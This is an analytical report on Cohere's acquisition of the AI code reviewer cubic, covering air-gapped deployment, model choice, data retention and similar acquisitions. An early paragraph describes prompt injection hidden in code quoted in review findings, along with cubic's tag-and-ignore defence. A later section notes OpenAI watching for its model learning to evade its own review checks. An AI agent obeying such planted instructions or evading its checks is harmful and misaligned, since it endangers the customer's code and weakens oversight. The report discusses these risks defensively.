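A simpler product could connect cubic to North. cubic already has a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. Agents can use it to start a review, list the open findings on a pull request, read the results of a codebase scan or mark a finding as a false positive. If North's agents can use the server, a security manager at a bank could ask North which payment systems have serious unfixed problems, without opening GitHub. But the bank would gain little control over its code, which would still go to cubic's cloud.

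The connection would also bring a new risk. Findings quote code and comments that other people wrote, and an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in that text. cubic wraps the text in tags and tells the agent not to follow any instructions inside them. This helps only if the agent's model follows that instruction, so the bank would be wise to limit what the agent is allowed to do.

### One flaw, before and after release

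Suppose the company in the earlier invoice example sells its software to hundreds of shops, which install it on their own servers. When a developer opens the pull request, cubic can detect that the change deletes the code limiting the search to the customer's own invoices, even though the description indicates that the developer only meant to record visits. This mismatch strongly suggests the deletion was a mistake. If cubic reports it, the developer can restore the code before any customer is at risk.

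Suppose cubic misses the flaw, or the company wasn't using cubic at the time, and AISLE's system searches the released code three years later. The code looks up an invoice by its number, and there is no deleted line to draw attention to the problem. The system has to infer that customers should see only their own invoices, perhaps from how the program protects their orders and addresses. It could then confirm the flaw by logging in to a test copy as one customer and requesting another's invoice.

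Repair is now much harder because the company has to correct every version it still supports, publish a CVE and persuade hundreds of shops to install the update. Even after they install it, the patch can't recover invoices that someone has already copied.

It is better to catch a flaw before merging, but cubic's reviewer can't do this for code a team merged before installing cubic, or for most of the outside code a company relies on. A bank may run curl on thousands of machines without ever seeing a curl pull request, whereas AISLE can search curl's code directly.

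A discovery by AISLE could also improve cubic's later reviews. After learning of the invoice leak, the team could write a custom agent to check new changes for the same mistake. Cohere hasn't announced a link between the two tools, but a developer could copy the lesson from one to the other by hand.

### Where cubic's scans overlap with AISLE

The division is less clear for merged code, because cubic's codebase scans search it too. Like AISLE's system, they look for unknown vulnerabilities, try to confirm them and propose fixes. Cohere has little reason to maintain both systems, and AISLE's is better proven. cubic's scans were still being tested in October, whereas AISLE's system has a public record and can already run in air-gapped networks.

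cubic's scans do cover some things that AISLE's published record doesn't, such as billing errors that lose money without exposing anything to an attacker. They also do more to get findings fixed. cubic uses a file in the repository that lists who is responsible for which code, or the history of changes if there is no such file, to send each finding to the right person or team. It can open a ticket in the team's project tracker. When someone merges a change, cubic checks whether it fixes any open finding in the affected files, and if so it marks the finding as resolved and records which change fixed it.

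Cohere could therefore use AISLE's system to find vulnerabilities and cubic's to report them and track the repairs. A team would lose less time working out who should look at a report and whether somebody had already dealt with it, though this wouldn't create more hours for fixing.

AISLE's firewall for software packages could also supply the malware detection that cubic's scans lack.

### What an air-gapped version would need

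Nearly every step of a cubic review used an outside connection. The table compares the service as it was in October 2026 with what an air-gapped version would need.

| Part | cubic in October 2026 | Air-gapped version |
| - | - | - |
| Models | Several outside providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Models on the customer's own hardware |
| Code host | GitHub only | A code host inside the network |
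| Workspaces for reviews and fixes | Isolated containers that cubic starts | Containers on the customer's machines |
| Library documentation and security notices | Current versions from outside sources | Local copies that staff update by hand |
| Logs and error reports | Connections to services such as Sentry and PostHog | A log system inside the network, or none |
| Accounts, payment and updates | GitHub sign-in, online billing, downloads | Local accounts, an offline licence, updates on physical media |

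The code host may be the easiest of these to replace. GitHub sells Enterprise Server, a version that organisations run on their own machines, and it can send notifications and accept comments much as the public site does. Customers who use GitLab or another host would wait longer, because cubic would need to build a new connection for each host.

Containers are also ordinary technology, but getting a project's libraries into them can be difficult on an air-gapped network. When cubic's agent fixes a bug, it tries to run the project's tests, which often start by downloading those libraries. The downloads fail on an air-gapped network unless the customer keeps local copies. Without working tests, the customer has much less evidence that the fixes are right.

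Local copies of documentation and security notices go out of date. If staff update them once a month, a scan could miss a library vulnerability disclosed three weeks earlier. The customer can update more often, but each time staff must check the files and carry them in.

Computing power is a less obvious problem. cubic's codebase scans run thousands of agents in parallel, which is practical in a large cloud. For example, a scan that kept 1,000 agents busy for six hours there would take five days on local hardware that could run only 50 at a time. Pull request reviews would share the same machines, so developers might wait longer for comments during a scan. The customer could buy more hardware, but it would sit idle between scans.

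cubic does have a version that developers run on their own computers, the command-line tool for checking code before they open a pull request. It isn't a shortcut to an air-gapped product. The tool signs in through cubic's website, loads the team's rules from cubic's servers and uses a model that cubic hosts. Developers can connect their own Claude or ChatGPT subscription instead, but then their code goes to Anthropic or OpenAI.

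Finally, an air gap would keep cubic's developers from seeing how many comments a customer acted on and how the customer voted, the measures they have used to judge improvements. If an update made that customer's reviews worse, the developers would find out only when the customer told them. The reviewer could still learn the customer's habits, because cubic keeps what it learns separate for each team.

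### Whether Cohere's models could do the job

An air-gapped reviewer can't use Claude or OpenAI's models through their makers' online services, so Cohere would have to supply another model. Its own candidates are Command A+ and, if it is still offered, North Mini Code. Neither Cohere nor cubic appears to have published a test of cubic's reviewer running on either model. The July 2026 Code Review Bench ranking, the latest to include cubic, doesn't show how well the reviewer would work on them, because it compares finished products and none of the leading ones is known to run on a Cohere model.

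Ordinary coding scores would help only a little. Most coding tests give a model a description of a problem and check whether its code solves it. A reviewer has to find problems that nobody has described, without flagging code that has none.

Much of cubic's quality would probably survive a change of model. cubic already uses different models for different tasks, so its software isn't built around a single one. The rules it learns from senior engineers, its custom agents and its lists of protected files are either text that another model could read or settings that don't need a model. Rivals can buy access to the same leading models, yet their scores on Code Review Bench have differed widely, which suggests that a tool's design matters a great deal. AISLE's "System over Model" thesis supports the same conclusion.

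All the companies could use the strongest models on the market, and some may have chosen better ones than others. The large differences between their designs therefore don't show how well any of the designs would work with a weaker model.

cubic's own choices suggest that the model matters too. Its founders told Anthropic that they picked Claude Sonnet 4 for its skill with tools and because its confidence scores were reliable. Both matter more in cubic's design than they would in a simple one, because cubic's agents decide for themselves which files to open. cubic also reserves its most capable models for Ultrareview, its most thorough review. For its command-line tool, it recommends that developers connect a Claude or ChatGPT subscription to get better models than the included one. Among the Claude models, it suggests Opus for the most thorough reviews and Haiku for speed.

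A model that is only slightly worse at each step of a review can also produce much worse reviews overall. Suppose a review takes ten steps, such as finding where a function is defined and checking what else calls it, and one wrong step spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would complete 82 per cent of such reviews correctly. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete only 60 per cent. A wrong step doesn't always spoil a real review, because the agent can notice the mistake and go back.

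If a bank's developers write code with Command and cubic also reviews it with Command, the model may miss its own mistakes. cubic currently uses models from several providers, which gives some protection against this. Cohere could keep that protection by letting customers run another company's open model alongside its own, though this could weaken its sales of Command.

So cubic's design would probably carry over to Cohere's models, but the reviews would be worse at first unless those models are about as good at code review as the ones they replace. To measure the difference, Cohere could run cubic's reviewer on a few hundred old pull requests with known bugs, once with the current models and once with its own, and compare precision and recall. Cohere's engineers could then judge the comments on new pull requests without knowing which model wrote them.

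Even a clear loss of quality might not rule out a product. A defence ministry with an air-gapped network can't use Claude's cloud service, so its alternatives are human reviewers, conventional scanning programs and other models it can run itself. An AI reviewer that finds fewer bugs than cubic's cloud service could still be worth buying for the ministry if it finds bugs those alternatives miss. A company that can use the cloud would have less reason to accept the lower quality.

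### What happens to customers' code

Customers of the cloud service have to trust cubic and its suppliers with their code. cubic encrypts data in transit and in storage. It also says that its model providers have agreed by contract not to train on customers' code, a commitment it was already making in May 2026. Providers that don't train on the code may still keep it for a time, and cubic's privacy page doesn't specify how long.

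The purchase complicates the manual's promise, which covers outside providers. Until November, cubic's owners didn't make their own models. Cohere does, and a large collection of code changes, with review comments and the developers' responses, would be useful for training a model to review code. No published statement suggests that Cohere plans to use cubic's data this way, and cubic's marketing also makes a broader promise never to train on customers' code. Customers may still want Cohere to confirm in writing that the promise applies to Command.

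cubic also reports that it complies with SOC 2 Type 1. SOC 2 is a standard for audits of how service companies protect their customers' data. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor judges whether a company's safeguards are well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 audit also tests whether they worked over a period, usually of several months. The two are easy to confuse, and cubic's own material conflicts on which one it has. The October manual gives Type 1, while a marketing page, cubic's *What AI code review tool is SOC 2 Type II certified?*, advertises the more demanding Type 2. A buyer can resolve this by asking for the auditor's report.

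The same marketing page has a similar problem with storage. cubic promises there to wipe code immediately after analysis and never to store it on external servers, and a short product summary also says that cubic wipes code after each review. But since January 2026 cubic has kept copies of codebases for what Sanglé-Ferrière called "a short window", of unspecified length. Even if cubic deletes every copy when the window closes, it isn't deleting the code immediately. Some of this marketing text may be out of date, since the product summary also advertises unlimited reviews, which cubic's plans no longer offered by October.

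Other features need to keep information about the code for longer. cubic writes a guide to each codebase it scans, and customers can return to a scan's findings to read an explanation of each problem and see the code around it. A list of unfixed vulnerabilities may be more useful to an attacker than the code itself, because the attacker doesn't have to find them.

One customer has complained publicly that cubic didn't answer his questions on these points. In a review dated 4 May 2026 on G2's *cubic Reviews*, the head of engineering at a small company praised the product's setup and early support. He then asked how long cubic kept code, who could see it and whether anyone could train on it. He wrote that he had received no reply for more than five weeks, even to a formal request to delete his data. This was the only review on the site and doesn't include cubic's side, so it can't show how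 cubic usually treats such requests. In October, cubic's privacy page still didn't say how long it keeps code.

cubic also needs considerable power over a customer's repositories. Its GitHub app asks for permission to change code, pull requests and workflow files, which control the automatic jobs that test and release software. cubic explains that it needs these permissions mainly for the agents that write fixes, and that they never push changes directly to the main branch. But that is a rule that cubic follows, and GitHub enforces it only if the customer also protects the branch. cubic recommends doing so. Customers can limit the app to certain repositories, but a team that wants only comments still has to grant the permissions for fixes.

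Running cubic on the customer's own machines would settle most of the questions about storage and training. The customer would decide how long to keep copies of its code, and no outside company would receive it. Cubic's permissions would be just as risky as before, because an attacker who took over a local installation could use them to change the customer's software. Cohere could reduce that risk by separating the reviewer from the agents that write fixes, so that customers who want only reviews can install a version without permission to change code.

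## What the purchases have in common and where they differ

All four companies in Cohere's 2026 deals have staff in Europe. Cohere says the deals expand its work in advanced models, healthcare, cybersecurity and software development. The deals differ widely in size and in how much Cohere has promised to do with what it bought.

### Cohere's four deals

| | Aleph Alpha | Reliant AI | AISLE | cubic |
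| - | - | - | - | - |
| Date and status | Final terms in September; probably not closed by 13 November | Bought in May | Letter of intent in October; closed in November | Closed by 13 November, with no earlier notice |
| Location | Heidelberg, with a Berlin headquarters to come | Montreal and Berlin | San Francisco and Prague | London |
| Staff | Perhaps 200 | About 30 | About 50 | Three or four when last counted |
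| What Cohere gets | Researchers, public-sector customers and German political backing | Researchers, biomedical data and drug-company customers | A system with a public record of finding vulnerabilities, and its makers | A code reviewer and its makers |
| Leaders' new posts | Chief operating officer, chief research officer | Not known | Head of Cohere Cyber, chief information security officer, vice president for AI security | None announced |
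| Product line | A service on Schwarz's STACKIT cloud, planned | North for Pharma, planned | Cohere Cyber | A "secure coding vertical", with no product named |

The staff figure for Aleph Alpha is a rough estimate, calculated by subtracting Cohere's present workforce of more than 800 from the more than 1,000 planned for the merged company.

cubic has by far the smallest known team and comes with the fewest public commitments. The fairest comparison is with Reliant, the next smallest. When The Logic (2026) reported that purchase on 19 May, Cohere was already planning the pharmaceutical version of North. Reliant also brought the kind of customers that Cohere wanted more of, along with the biomedical datasets that Chowdhry (2026) mentions in *Cohere Acquires Reliant AI To Expand Into Biopharma And Healthcare*. cubic's known customers are mostly young software companies, while Cohere looks for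 banks, hospitals and public bodies.

Cohere may be silent about cubic only because the startup is small. Few companies announce the job titles of three or four people. But a team that small can't give Cohere much political standing in Britain, the way Aleph Alpha does in Germany, so cubic's software or engineers have to justify the price.

### Cursor and Graphite

A year earlier, Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, bought Graphite, a much larger review company. Graphite's chief executive announced on 19 December 2025 that it had signed an agreement to join Cursor (Lutsky, 2025, *Building the future of software development with Cursor*). According to *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* (Nolan, 2025), Graphite had more than 500 client companies, and Cursor was paying in cash and shares. The companies did not disclose the price, but *Cursor acquires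 Graphite in massive AI developer deal* (Gülen, 2025) cites reports that it was far above the $290 million at which investors had last valued Graphite.

Cursor already had an AI reviewer, Bugbot. Besides its own reviewer, Graphite sold tools for managing changes. These included "stacked" pull requests, which split a large change into small ones that build on each other, and a queue that merges them in order. Lutsky promised that Graphite's product and brand would continue, that its whole team would join Cursor, and that the companies would combine the best of Graphite's reviewer and Bugbot.

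Graphite appears to have kept selling its AI reviewer, Diamond, under another name after the sale. Atlas writes that Diamond was "deprecated and folded into Cursor's BugBot" after the sale, which seems wrong, or at least premature. Atlas probably took the retirement of the Diamond name to mean that the product had ended. In October 2025, before the sale, Graphite had already merged Diamond into its main plans and begun selling its reviews as part of Graphite Agent. Graphite's manual still listed AI reviews in May 2026, and on 30 August Qodex, a competitor, found unlimited AI reviews on Graphite's price page for $40 per user per month. Another competitor's guide, CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review*, describes Diamond as gone only "as a brand".

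Some of Graphite's work moved into Cursor. In the Cursor forum thread *New github review system*, someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff attributed a new review system to the Graphite purchase. The system was due in June 2026 for Teams and Enterprise customers. By late September, the "Review" link in Cursor's website menu led to Bugbot, and the menu didn't list Graphite.

Existing customers therefore kept their service, though at new prices that Graphite had decided on before the sale. Graphite told them they would move to the new Team plan at their first renewal after 8 January 2026. Teams that had paid for both the core features and Diamond saved five dollars per user per month.

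Cursor (2026) then announced on 14 August that SpaceX had bought it. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. By the end of November Cursor had become Grok Build, named after SpaceX's own models, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. It is unclear whether Graphite's reviewer lost OpenAI's models too, but a team that chose Graphite in the autumn of 2025 had a reviewer owned by SpaceX less than a year later.

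### Cognition and Corridor

The security startup Corridor joined Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, on 28 October 2026, about two weeks before Cohere announced its purchase of cubic. In *Corridor is Joining Cognition*, Cable and Ramaswami (2026) explain that they and their team will work on Devin Security. They had founded Corridor almost two years earlier. Cognition's president was one of their first advisers, and they had worked with its chief security officer before.

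Corridor's founders thank their customers but don't say whether the product will stay on sale or how long existing customers can use it. Cohere hasn't answered these questions about cubic either, whereas Lutsky addressed them for Graphite on the day he announced the deal. A buyer that values a startup's customers has good reason to reassure them at once, so silence is weak evidence that the buyer wants the staff more than the business.

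The two autumn deals also emphasize security more than Graphite's did. Lutsky wrote mainly about speed, while Cable and Ramaswami wrote about attackers who use AI agents, and Cohere wants cubic's team to work on secure coding.

Cursor had moved in the same direction in September, when it released one bot that finds and fixes security problems and another that watches changes after their release. Lalkaka announced both in *Bots for the last mile*. He had co-founded Firetiger, a startup whose agents monitored software in use, and had joined Cursor six weeks earlier, according to Prades in *Firetiger joins Cursor*.

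### Review as part of the coding tool

One explanation for these purchases is that review belongs inside the tool that writes the code. Lutsky argues for this when he describes a single platform where people and agents write, review and merge changes. A combined tool could also use the developer's exact request, whereas a separate reviewer has to infer it from the pull request and any linked ticket.

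The combined tool also has a price advantage. In September 2026, Cursor's $40-per-user monthly Teams plan included reviews by Bugbot, according to *Cursor* by the price tracker ChangeRadar. A team on that plan would pay twice for code review if it also bought a separate reviewer, so the separate one would have to be clearly better.

The large AI companies have the same advantage. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. Some developers don't use a dedicated reviewer. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes using a general coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, to sort batches of incoming pull requests.

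But OpenAI's reviewer and Anthropic's Claude Ship both work on GitHub pull requests, as cubic does. OpenAI's reviewer also comments on code written by hand. These products share a subscription or a parent company with a coding agent, but they don't need to be part of the same program. The companies may therefore have made the purchases more for the advantages of selling tools together than out of any technical need to combine them.

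### The case for an independent reviewer

Companies that sell only checking tools argue the opposite. CodeRabbit advertises "independent AI code review" in *Governance & Control for Agentic Development*, and Greptile lists "Independence" among its product features. Qodo still sells its own reviewer. CodeRabbit says it has raised $143 million, so some investors expect a market for separate reviewers to last.

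One argument for an independent reviewer is that a model may miss the mistakes it tends to make. This is a better argument than the ability to check code from any vendor, because the large companies' reviewers do that too. OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They found that developers changed their code after 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's agent, compared with 53 per cent for those written by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in the agent's, but OpenAI considers it similarly effective on both and sees no meaningful weakening of oversight.

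The gap is consistent with a shared blind spot, but it could have other causes. For example, bugs that survive in an agent's code may be harder to find because the agent has already avoided or fixed the easy ones. The test of known bugs is also limited because its list came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so it leaves out any bug that both the reviewer and the people missed. A fairer test would give the same AI-written code to reviewers built on the model that wrote it and to reviewers built on another company's model, and would use a list of bugs from a third source.

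A code review tool bought from a separate company may still use the same model as the coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model caught about four per cent more labelled bugs in tests for CodeRabbit. If OpenAI's agent writes a change and CodeRabbit checks it with an OpenAI model, the two have different instructions and tools but may share weaknesses. An independent company is, however, free to change models. Graphite's owner lost some of that freedom when OpenAI withdrew.

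An independent reviewer can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the code. Greptile is testing a feature called TREX that runs the changed software. For this work, *How Should an LLM See a Computer?* (SK, 2026) compared ways for seven OpenAI models to operate a computer. A large company could build the same feature.

Customers' needs also affect which reviewer is best. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They judge a comment by its expected value:

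value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a review comment has a 20 per cent chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes another ten minutes of attention if it is wrong. If catching a real bug would save a small team an hour, the comment's expected value is 12 − 10 − 8, or minus six minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. If catching the same bug would save a bank 100 hours, the expected value is 1,200 − 10 − 8, or 1,182 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. Banks may therefore want more comments than most developers do. They don't necessarily need an independent company for that, because OpenAI lets teams adjust its reviewer with written instructions.

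Neither explanation fits every case. Cursor and Cognition brought code checking closer to their coding agents, but Graphite's reviewer was still sold separately eight months after the company's purchase was announced. Independent companies still compete near the top of Code Review Bench, though none of the cases shows that customers choose them for their independence.

### What this means for cubic

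The argument for selling code review with a coding agent applies only weakly to Cohere, which has no widely used coding agent. In mid-2026, Cohere described North Mini Code as its "first model for developers". Its customers probably write most of their code with other companies' tools, so Cohere would gain little by making cubic work only with its own.

That could make cubic more independent than CodeRabbit in one respect, because a reviewer running on Command would usually be checking code that another company's model wrote. This helps only if Command is good enough at finding bugs. Greptile's tests are somewhat encouraging, though indirect. SK found that better ways of reading and clicking on a screen more than doubled the scores of weaker models but barely helped the strongest. If the same holds for code review, cubic's design could make up for part of the gap between Command and Claude.

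Regulated organisations also have reasons to want separate checks. Banks, for example, commonly require someone other than the author to approve a code change. An AI reviewer from another supplier fits that requirement better than one from the company whose agent wrote the code, though an auditor may still insist on a human reviewer.

Cohere would face competition even for customers that can't send their code outside their organisation. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a free tool that uses fixed rules to select and group files before a language model examines them. An organisation with capable engineers could adapt such a tool instead of buying one, although some governments would hesitate to rely on software from a Chinese company. Cohere would have to offer better reviews, or support that a free tool lacks.

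The other deals are a poor guide to what will happen to cubic's current customers. Graphite's customers kept their service, but Graphite had hundreds of client companies and probably cost Cursor several hundred million dollars. If cubic's reported $1 million in annual recurring revenue is right, it brings in less than 0.5% as much as Cohere. Closing cubic's cloud service would cost Cohere little money, but cubic would lose the developer replies that help it improve its reviews.

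Firetiger shows how quickly a startup's founders can contribute to a buyer's products. If cubic's team worked at the same pace, Cohere would have a secure coding product to announce by Christmas. But Cursor could release its bots online to developers who already used its tools, while many of Cohere's customers need software they can install and inspect themselves.
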